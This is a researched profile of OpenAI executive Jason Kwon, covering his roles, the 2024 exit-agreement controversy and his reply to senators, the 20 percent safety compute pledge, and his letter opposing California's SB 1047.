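# Jason Kwon's legal, policy and strategy work at OpenAI

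## Kwon's career and his responsibilities at OpenAI

Jason Kwon is the chief strategy officer of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. He became its general counsel in 2021 and took his current post in July 2023. Since then he has overseen OpenAI's legal and policy work, along with a changing set of other teams. He signed, answered for or defended the company's position in disputes over the exit agreements it gave departing employees, SB 1047 (a 2024 California bill on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time), and the subpoenas it sent to nonprofit critics in 2025.

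### From engineer to chief strategy officer

Kwon worked as a software engineer and product manager before he practised law. He has a bachelor's degree from Georgetown University and a law degree from the University of California, Berkeley. *Jason Kwon*, a speaker biography from Stanford Law School, lists him as a former associate at the law firm Goodwin, assistant general counsel at the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, and general counsel of Y Combinator Continuity, an investment fund attached to the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Legal Dive, a trade publication for company lawyers, reports that he was also general counsel of ZeroDown, a real estate start-up, which his official biographies leave out.

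Kwon became OpenAI's general counsel in 2021, according to Legal Dive. Observer's list of the company's executives says he became chief strategy officer in July 2023, after a little over two years as general counsel, which would put his start around the spring of 2021. Che Chang, then deputy general counsel, took over as top lawyer in July 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *‘Supercool’* (2023) reported at the time. Legal Dive also says that OpenAI replaced Kwon with Chang when it promoted Kwon, so he never held both titles at once. All three disputes became public after the handover, when Chang was general counsel.

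A general counsel advises a company's leaders on the law, runs the legal department, and manages the company's response to lawsuits and regulators. The client is the company, not its chief executive, and a lawyer writing for a client argues the client's position whether or not he would have chosen it. At OpenAI the job goes well beyond contracts and litigation. Burton Awards' *Che Chang*, a biography of Kwon's successor, describes a team that helps oversee "legal, regulatory, and policy issues" arising from large AI models. Legal Dive noted that around the time Kwon handed over the job, those issues included a Federal Trade Commission investigation, a suit over scraping personal data from the internet, and a copyright class action whose plaintiffs included the comedian Sarah Silverman.

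The title "chief strategy officer" has no settled meaning. Observer described Kwon's job as overseeing strategy, particularly investments, and shaping OpenAI's direction as competition grew. His biographies describe it more as overseeing a group of departments, including legal. Chang still ran the legal department in October 2025, when he gave an interview for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025). Most likely, Chang has done the general counsel's job since 2023 under Kwon's supervision.

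### The nonprofit, the business and the crisis of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit business under the nonprofit to raise the money that large AI models require, and it capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the business and had to put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work better than people) benefits all of humanity. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by late 2023 but had no vote on the board. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured the business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose.

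The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, attributes the decision to distrust that had built up over time. In the winter of 2022, for example, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The directors failed to persuade OpenAI's executives and employees that Altman should go. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and Altman returned within five days.

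Kwon was about four months into his new post when Altman was dismissed. The next night, a Saturday, he sent employees a memo saying OpenAI was "optimistic" that Altman and Greg Brockman, the co-founder who had left with him, would rejoin (Fortune, 2023). Fortune also reported that by Sunday the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, and other executives were pushing the board to reinstate the two men and wanted the directors to resign as part of the deal. The memo shows that Kwon was telling staff which way the talks were going, but it is not evidence that he conducted them.

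In a better-known episode from that week, according to Toner, an OpenAI lawyer pressed her to give way, warning that the dismissal might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duty (a director's legal duty of care and loyalty) unless she resigned immediately. Fortune (2023), citing her interview with The Wall Street Journal, did not name the lawyer, and the episode should not be attributed to Kwon. He had a law degree, but so did Chang, who was general counsel by then, and the rest of the legal staff.

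### What the chief strategy officer oversees

The most direct record of Kwon's departments is the short biography that conferences and award bodies publish for him, which has changed several times. Stanford Law School has an early version and a longer one, both titled *Jason Kwon*. Gold House, an organisation that honours Asian Pacific leaders, also has two versions under that title, and the later one matches the longer Stanford text word for word. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) published another version for one of its events. The longer texts share so many phrases that OpenAI probably supplied a single biography and kept revising it.

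| Biography | Work listed under Kwon | Clue to its date |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Law School, short version | None | None |
| Gold House, earlier copy | Policy, legal, social impact research | Banner inviting nominations for 2026 |
| Stanford Law School, longer version, and Gold House, later copy | Policy, legal, risk, social impact research, people, international | Gold House banner inviting nominations for 2027 |
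| GASA | Policy, legal, risk, social impact research, international, marketing, communications | Marketing came under Kwon in April 2026 |

The text beneath a banner may have been written at a different time, so these clues are imprecise. They still show that Gold House replaced the short list with the long one between the two rounds of nominations, probably during 2026. Every version that lists teams includes policy and legal.

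Reports on OpenAI's reshuffles explain most of the additions. International work had belonged to the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, who took charge of international expansion in March 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). Then in April 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran most of the business side of OpenAI, went on medical leave and divided up her duties in a memo to staff. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reports that Kwon, the chief financial officer Sarah Friar and the chief revenue officer Denise Dresser split the oversight of business and operations. It also reports that OpenAI's government work and "OpenAI for Countries", its programme of partnerships with national governments, moved into Kwon's strategy organisation.

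Kwon also took over marketing in the same reshuffle. The chief marketing officer, Kate Rouch, stepped down to recover from cancer, and her interim replacement, Gary Briggs, reported to Kwon, according to techyes' *Openais agi boss is taking a leave of absence*, a repost of a news story. Kwon may have taken over communications too. The previous December, when the communications chief Hannah Wong was leaving, OpenAI had her team's interim head report to Rouch, according to Axios' *OpenAI comms chief Hannah Wong to depart the company* (2025). If that arrangement was still in place in April, communications passed to Kwon with the rest of Rouch's department. The GASA text includes both marketing and communications, so it most likely dates from between April and November 2026.

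Kwon's responsibility for "people", meaning human resources, is harder to establish. The post of chief people officer was vacant from August 2025, when Julia Villagra left, until OpenAI hired Arvind KC from the games company Roblox, according to techyes' *Openai new chief people officer executive c suite*. Kwon may have run the department during the vacancy, or KC may have reported to him afterwards. OpenAI's *Arvind KC appointed Chief People Officer* (2026), dated 24 February, puts KC in charge of hiring, onboarding and staff development and quotes Simo, but it does not mention Kwon, so it settles neither point. The GASA text omits "people", but this does not prove that Kwon lost the department, since the later Gold House copy still includes it.

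Simo's position bears on how much independence Kwon had. In August 2025, a techyes report said she would probably oversee the leaders of policy, legal, marketing and human resources, although OpenAI had not yet settled the reporting lines. That would have put a layer between Kwon and Altman. Any such layer ended in July 2026, when Simo permanently gave up her full-time role. OpenAI did not plan to replace her. *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reported that much of her job went to Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, and to Kwon, with a smaller share going to Friar. Brockman gained more than Kwon, keeping the ChatGPT product business, and PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) cites CNBC's description of him as the "new second-in-command".

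A month later Dresser and Lightcap were leaving too, along with the heads of ethics and safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes Brockman building a new leadership team ahead of an expected stock market listing. Of the three executives who had divided responsibility for the business side in April, Kwon and Friar remained.

### Who runs policy, and whether the remit shrank

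Several people share what outsiders would call OpenAI's policy work. Chris Lehane, a political strategist who worked in the Clinton White House, leads global affairs, which covers the company's dealings with governments and the public. Ann O'Leary, a litigator with long experience in government, joined as vice president of global policy in January 2026 (Jenner & Block, *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI*, 2026). On 2 November 2026, OpenAI added Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as a national security adviser and filed the announcement under global affairs.

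Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, reports to Kwon, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*. OpenAI hired Ball to lead a new team called Strategic Futures from 6 July 2026. The team studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and the relationship between AI companies, governments and society. In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, Ball described his role more specifically as shaping the company's frontier AI policy and its internal governance.

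Whether Lehane reports to Kwon is less certain. If Kwon oversees policy and international work, as his biographies say, at least part of Lehane's work should fall under him. But Lehane is a prominent executive himself, and a list of departments in a speaker biography does not show that he takes instructions from Kwon. Sources also differ on who oversees communications. Axios reported in December 2025 that the team's interim head would answer to the marketing chief, whereas Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*, says Lehane led the team from Wong's departure in January onwards. The GASA biography puts the same team under Kwon. All three could be true if Lehane ran communications and answered to Kwon for it, but that is a guess.

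On 3 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Jill Hazelbaker would leave Uber to become its chief corporate affairs officer, starting in early December. She reports to Brockman. Another executive therefore now oversees communications, which one of Kwon's biographies had listed among his responsibilities, and his remit is smaller to that extent. It is unclear whether marketing moved too.

Kwon's role has still grown since 2025. Within about four months, he gained the government work, the partnerships with other countries, a share of Simo's responsibilities and Ball's team. Giving up communications offsets only a small part of that growth.

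Kwon appears to have kept responsibility for policy. Forlini describes Hazelbaker's job as global communications and public trust, and reports no transfer of the policy teams. This isn't certain, because "corporate affairs" includes lobbying at many companies. Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI taps former Uber executive Jill Hazelbaker to lead corporate affairs*, also describes her as in charge of how OpenAI engages the public and "the institutions influencing AI's future", which surely include regulators. Still, the best reading as of early December 2026 is that O'Leary and Lehane do much of the daily work, Ball's team works on the longer-term questions, and Kwon is the senior executive over policy.

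### Company positions and Kwon's own words

Kwon oversees so many departments that he may not have made all the decisions he puts his name to. In his November 2023 memo, he told staff how OpenAI saw the talks over Altman's return, but not what he privately thought of the dismissal. His statement to Axios about Ball is more personal, because in it he argues in his own voice for hiring a critic of the industry. "We won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing," he said, and he argued that OpenAI would be better for having Ball test its thinking. The statement doesn't show whether the hire was his idea.

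The documents in the three disputes need the same care. A letter that Kwon signed for OpenAI states the company's position, and a post under his own name shows how he argues for it, but neither proves who made the decision.

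## The exit agreements of 2024 and the letter to senators

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had to sign a legal release to keep their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. The release also barred them from criticising OpenAI indefinitely. Vox revealed the terms that month and then published leaked documents, one with Kwon's signature.

### How the exit papers worked

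OpenAI paid its employees partly in units of a holding company, Aestas Management Company. In a separation letter, OpenAI (2024) told people who resigned that, under section 4 of the agreements granting them these units, they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep any vested units.

A release of claims normally means giving up the right to sue a former employer. OpenAI's version, headed "General Release", also restricted what the employee could say. Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the agreement's terms secret forever from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser and immediate family. Paragraph 14, a non-disparagement agreement, barred derogatory statements to any third party "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". If the employee broke either promise, paragraph 11 let OpenAI take the equity back. In return for signing, the employee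 only got to keep units that had already vested. The secrecy clause helps to explain why so few outsiders knew about these terms.

The release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days. Vox reviewed two cases with this deadline. One employee asked for another week, and OpenAI replied that it needed the signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Both should still have had time to sign later under the 60 days in the grant agreements, but only if OpenAI sent a new copy. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

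OpenAI had further leverage because its shares did not trade on any market. Employees could realistically sell only in a tender offer, an organised sale to buyers the company had approved. OpenAI had held three by June 2024, according to CNBC (2024), and former employees could typically sell only months after current staff. The holding company's documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned him in new papers that he would be shut out of future tender offers unless he signed. He would still have owned the units but might have been unable to sell them for years, so OpenAI could make equity close to worthless in practice while truthfully denying that it had cancelled any.

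### Kwon's signature and apology

Altman apologised the day after Vox's first report, writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that OpenAI had never clawed any back. He said he had not known about the provision and should have. Vox then found his signature on the holding company's incorporation documents of 10 April 2023, which contained several clauses allowing OpenAI to cancel equity or block its sale.

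Kwon apologised to staff in a message that leaked to Vox. He acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019, wrote that "the team did catch this ~month ago", and said the delay "is on me". Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into documents that Altman signed. Kwon replied with a statement that did not answer the question but said the company was sorry for the distress and was working to fix the problem.

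The leaked separation letter bears the signatures of Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people. The letter is short and states the 60-day condition in one plain sentence, so if Kwon read it, he knew that departing employees stood to lose vested equity. It is less certain that he read it. The letter dates from 2024 but gives his title as general counsel, a post he had handed to Chang in July 2023. Most likely, OpenAI was reusing an old template that already had his signature on it. He may instead have kept the title at OpenAI GP, LLC, the affiliate for which he signed.

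Kwon's signature on the letter is weaker evidence that he knew about the ban on criticism, because the letter mentions only a "release of claims agreement". Business Insider reported that Kwon was among the executives who signed separation agreements containing the non-disclosure language. But in the leaked documents, the restrictions are in the General Release, and its signature page names Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Gizmodo distinguished the letter from the release and attributed the release to Lightcap.

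None of this clears Kwon. He probably did not write the provision, which was two years old when he joined, but he then ran the legal department for about two years while it was in force. A general counsel is supposed to know what the company's standard contracts contain, especially a term this unusual. Kwon seems to have accepted as much when he took the blame for the delay. Altman said outright that he did not know about the provision, whereas Kwon said in his published remarks that the team had been slow to "catch" it. He could have meant that nobody had noticed it, or that people had seen it for years without recognising the problem. Either would be a serious failure for a legal department, but only the first would mean that the department did not know about the provision.

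OpenAI said in its defence that it had never taken away vested equity, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". That may well be true, but according to Vox most departing employees gave in and signed, so the company rarely had reason to carry out the threat.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI told former employees in writing on 23 May 2024 that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, as Bloomberg (2024) reported. It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that it bound the company as well as the employee.

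OpenAI changed its rules on selling shares a month later. In June, CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) described an internal document that gave current and former staff the same sales limit. In at least two earlier rounds, former employees could sell up to $2 million and current ones up to $10 million. OpenAI also stopped excluding former employees who had joined competitors, and it promised not to use a clause that let it force people to sell their units back at "fair market value". Current staff kept priority if sellers offered more shares than investors wanted.

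These changes are hard to reconcile with an OpenAI spokesperson's statement to Vox in May that former employees had historically been eligible to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". Everyone who took part may have received the same price, but people at competitors had not been allowed to join the official offers.

OpenAI applied the new policy to an actual share sale. Fortune (2024) reported in December that OpenAI had loosened the rules for its latest tender offer, and raised the possibility that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, could sell any OpenAI shares he owned.

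### The senators' questions and Kwon's reply

Five US senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 with twelve questions about safety and employment practices. They were the Democrats Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner and the independent Angus King. Kwon signed the reply, dated 31 July, almost two weeks before their deadline.

The senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. Kwon confirmed this, with the same exception for mutual agreements, according to NDTV. He wrote that the company had told staff in May that the provisions were void and had followed up in July with another notice and updated documents. OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois later told The Washington Post (2024), without mentioning the exception, that the company had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees".

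Kwon was much less direct about tender offers. The senators had asked OpenAI to commit to removing any other provisions that could penalise employees for speaking out, such as the power to stop people selling equity in a tender offer. Kwon replied that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, would not do so regardless of what people had signed, and had updated its documents accordingly. Within days, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman correctly objected that this repeated the promise about cancellation but left the question about selling unanswered. Two months before Kwon's reply, Vox had shown that OpenAI could leave someone's equity intact and still threaten to block its sale, and the senators had cited that article.

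The omission is odd, because OpenAI could have cited the policy it sent to staff in June, which was a decent answer. Stein-Perlman was puzzled too, since the company had good reason to reassure people. Perhaps Kwon or the lawyers who worked on the letter did not want to promise Congress anything about future share sales, though this is a guess. Equal treatment therefore remained a company policy, which OpenAI could change more easily than a written commitment to five senators.

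The senators also asked how employees could raise concerns and whether they were safe from retaliation. Kwon pointed to an anonymous "Integrity Line", introduced in March 2024, and to an employee handbook that prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency. Asked about independent testing, he wrote that OpenAI had consulted more than 100 outside experts on the risks of GPT-4o, the model it had released in May. The senators also wanted OpenAI to commit to letting government agencies test its next foundation model before release. Kwon wrote that OpenAI was "moving towards an agreement" on early access with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. He therefore addressed government testing without making the commitment, so Stein-Perlman went too far in complaining that the letter ignored all the important questions, including this one.

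### The 20 percent compute pledge

The senators first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. OpenAI had made that commitment in 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. OpenAI promised that work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

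The promise was smaller than the senators' wording suggests. It covered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total then grew tenfold, the full pledge would come to only 2 percent of the new total. OpenAI also had until July 2027 to deliver the computing power, with no yearly minimum.

By the time the senators wrote, the team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike had resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI had reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20 percent. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first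 with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

Kwon answered that OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety "over a multi-year period". He added that the commitment had always been meant for safety efforts "happening across our company, not just to a specific team", and that OpenAI was still upholding it.

Stein-Perlman at first accused OpenAI of rewriting history because, as far as he knew, everyone had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team. The opening lines of the announcement encourage that reading, because they introduce the team and then dedicate the compute "to this effort". But further down, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and added that "we expect many teams to contribute". Stein-Perlman later posted a correction that took account of this passage and said the pledge was for aligning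 superintelligence, whichever teams did the work.

His corrected version is the better reading. Kwon was right that OpenAI had never reserved the compute for a single team, but wrong to describe its purpose as "AI safety". OpenAI had reserved it for superintelligence alignment. Kwon's broader term could include work on making current products such as ChatGPT safer, which would let OpenAI count much more of its ordinary work towards the 20 percent. In 2023 OpenAI had described the new team's work as "in addition to" its existing efforts on current models and on risks such as misuse and disinformation. That description is about the team rather than the compute, so it doesn't settle the matter alone, but it shows that OpenAI distinguished superintelligence alignment from safety work in general.

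Kwon also replaced "four years" with "a multi-year period", which removed the deadline. His phrase "had secured" was accurate, but a reader who did not know the original pledge would easily miss that it fixed the amount at the 2023 level. The next day, Altman was even less precise, posting that OpenAI was committed to giving safety "at least 20% of the computing resources", which is a far larger promise if taken literally.

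Kahn's reporting shows that OpenAI was giving far too few resources to the team it had called its main bet. It does not prove that the company broke the pledge as written, because three of the four years remained. The senators had asked what steps OpenAI was taking to meet the 20 percent pledge. Kwon replied that the company was upholding the commitment but gave no amounts or schedule, so nobody outside OpenAI could check his claim.

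### Grassley's inquiry and the complaint to the SEC

Whistleblowers from OpenAI had meanwhile complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that the company's agreements broke an SEC rule against obstructing people who want to report possible violations. They outlined the complaint in a letter of 1 July 2024 to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. Warren and Trahan (2024), a Democratic senator and representative, quoted the specific charges in a letter to Altman. The whistleblowers alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, that the agreements themselves were secret, and that employees had to give up the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

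The leaked General Release supports some of these charges better than others. Employees who signed it waived "any monetary or other recovery" if a government agency pursued a claim on their behalf, though whether that covers a reward paid by the SEC itself is a legal question. They also needed the chief operating officer's written consent before disclosing proprietary information. But paragraph 5 preserved the right to give information to "any state or federal agency", which weakens the charge that the document made no exception for regulators. The complaint also covered other agreements, so this release alone can't refute it.

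Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, took up the complaint. On 19 and 29 July, his staff asked OpenAI for records. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time. He set a deadline of 15 August. His spokesperson told The Washington Post that OpenAI had not yet handed over the documents his staff requested. Bourgeois responded that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency.

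Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, considered the senators' requests "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect of the agreements, according to Whistleblowers Blog. Warren and Trahan were not satisfied with Kwon's reply. On 8 August they asked for the May and July notices he had mentioned and for every version of the employee handbook since January 2022. They also asked which document would prevail if the handbook allowed a disclosure that an employee's contract prohibited.

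## The letter against SB 1047 and the case for federal regulation

Three weeks after answering the senators' questions about OpenAI's voluntary safety promises, Kwon signed a letter opposing SB 1047. The bill would have turned promises of that kind into legal duties, and Kwon argued that such duties should come from the federal government, not California.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have applied to very few developers. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated the computing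 thresholds starting in 2027.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a redacted safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general, and from 2026 had to hire an outside auditor every year.

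The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. The bill also protected employees who told the state about dangers, and it created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations.

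### Kwon's arguments and the replies

Kwon's letter to Wiener (OpenAI, 2024) is dated 21 August, a week before the Assembly voted. He wrote as "we" throughout, so the arguments are the company's, and it is unclear from the letter which he would have made on his own account. He first acknowledged that OpenAI supported the intent of some provisions, especially the aim of developing and deploying frontier models safely. He also accepted that states had a role in addressing deepfakes and bias in hiring, and in building infrastructure such as data centres and power plants.

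His main argument was that federal agencies had the relevant expertise. He wrote that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were "best managed by the federal government", whose defence, intelligence and standards agencies had the technical knowledge and could handle the international consequences. This is the strongest point in the letter, but under SB 1047 developers, not California, would have tested models for these risks, and they would have had to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. The bill also reserved one seat on the board for an expert in these weapons, and it would not have applied where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

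The argument is stronger against the bill's enforcement. To win a case, the attorney general might have had to persuade a court that a developer had taken an unreasonable risk with biological weapons, and a state law office may not have the specialists for that. Senator Scott Wiener didn't address this difficulty in his office's statement the same day, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He replied that testing for catastrophic harm could only strengthen national security, and cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. Both had the kind of federal experience Kwon was talking about, and neither thought the bill threatened national security.

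Kwon also warned that states would compete with the federal government for scarce talent and so "dilute the already limited expertise across agencies". Few people can do this work, but a nine-member board and some extra state staff would not have needed many of them, and AI companies surely draw far more specialists away from government than California would have. The annual audits might have required more specialists than the board and staff, though Kwon did not mention them.

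He next argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation, while a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its lead over China. The worry about a patchwork is that other states will follow California with different rules, and a company that sells the same model everywhere will have to satisfy all of them. He added that the choice between open and closed models affects export controls and investment rules, which are federal matters.

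Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but he did not expect it to. He said that by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law. The next day, two former OpenAI employees replied in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom and legislative leaders, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They pointed out that Congress could preempt California's law if it ever did act. SB 1047 itself had a clause giving way to federal preemption. The bill therefore would not have blocked a federal law, and the dispute was over whether California should wait for one.

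Kwon offered weak evidence that a federal law was coming. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI and three bills that he presented as examples of efforts "to regulate frontier AI models". By his own description, the Future of AI Innovation Act would give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, the CREATE AI Act would widen access to research resources, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would train workers. None of those provisions would require a developer to do anything before releasing a dangerous model. Saunders and Kokotajlo called the federal efforts "woefully inadequate", which is harsh but correct if the efforts are judged as a replacement for SB 1047.

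Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the executive order, which he said included voluntary commitments. This is a mistake, and it makes commitments that nobody could enforce sound more like regulation. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and companies do not sign it. OpenAI had made its voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, three months before the order, and Kwon had the sequence right earlier in the letter.

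Finally, Kwon predicted that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". Wiener called this a "tired argument" that the industry had also made about the privacy law. He said moving would not help because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. Saunders and Kokotajlo called the fears "contrived" and recalled that OpenAI had said the same about the European Union's AI Act.

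These replies address the risk that companies might relocate to escape the law, but not Lofgren's other possibility, that a developer might keep a model out of California. That was never very likely, since it would mean giving up customers in the country's most populous state, and Kwon named no company that planned to do it.

### Whether the letter criticised the bill

Wiener's best-known reply was that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That is a slight exaggeration, since Kwon named the safety and security protocols, the attorney general's enforcement powers and the Board of Frontier Models. But he objected to state bodies being in charge of them. He did not argue that the protocols were unworkable, the penalties too high or the thresholds in the wrong place.

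Wiener went further and said OpenAI appeared to acknowledge that the core provisions were "reasonable and implementable". The letter does not support this. A company that thinks a state should not regulate frontier models at all has little reason to argue over the details, so its silence about them doesn't show that it agrees with them.

Anthropic responded to the bill quite differently. In *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*, Brice (2024) reported that Anthropic had objected to specific parts of an earlier version, including the attorney general's power to sue for negligence before any disaster had happened. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting requirements.

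Saunders and Kokotajlo presented this as the constructive approach, even though they disliked some of Anthropic's changes. They wrote that OpenAI had "instead chosen to fearmonger and offer excuses". The comparison is fair, though they were hardly neutral. They had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI, and they listed its exit agreements among the reasons the public should not trust it either. In Kwon's defence, no amendment could turn a state bill into a federal one. But he could have asked California to accept federal testing in place of its own requirements, and OpenAI asked for something very similar a year later.

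### The employees' letter, the votes and the veto

Some OpenAI employees publicly disagreed with the company. On 9 September, about 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies backed the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The group included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put the total at 113 and cited a count by The San Francisco Standard, which found 37 current employees of companies that opposed the bill among the supporters, including 15 at OpenAI.

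OpenAI had told its employees that they were free to sign. In October 2025, Kwon wrote that staff could express their views on regulation "even if they disagree with the company, like during the 1047 debate", and linked to an earlier post about it. thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a commentary very hostile to OpenAI, reproduces his statement and describes the linked post as OpenAI telling employees they could sign a petition supporting the bill. Fifteen people are too few to show what most staff thought, but the company does seem to have let employees dissent only months after it dropped its lifelong ban on criticism by people who left.

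The legislature had already passed the bill by then. The Assembly approved it by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate followed the next day by 29 to 9, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a page on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, gives the final votes as 48 to 16 and 30 to 9, probably because members changed or added votes after the roll call.

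Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting.

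Newsom's reasons for the veto differed from Kwon's. Newsom disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He shared OpenAI's concern about innovation, but so did many other opponents of the bill. Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed and the US Chamber of Commerce had also opposed it. The veto message does not mention OpenAI, and there is no good reason to credit Kwon's letter with the veto.

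### What became of the federal alternative

Most of the federal efforts that Kwon relied on ended within five months of the letter. The three bills expired in early January 2025, when the Congress considering them ended, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January. The AI Safety Institute survived, but the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

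After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener drew on it for SB 53, a much milder California bill that dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, describes a law that requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, protects whistleblowers, and creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

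OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, while legislators were still negotiating SB 53. Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, signed this letter, and Kwon did not. Lehane (2025) repeated much of the 2024 case, including the federal government's expertise, competition with China, and the danger of pushing companies out of California. But instead of asking the state to stay out again, Lehane asked it to treat frontier developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already committed to testing with CAISI.

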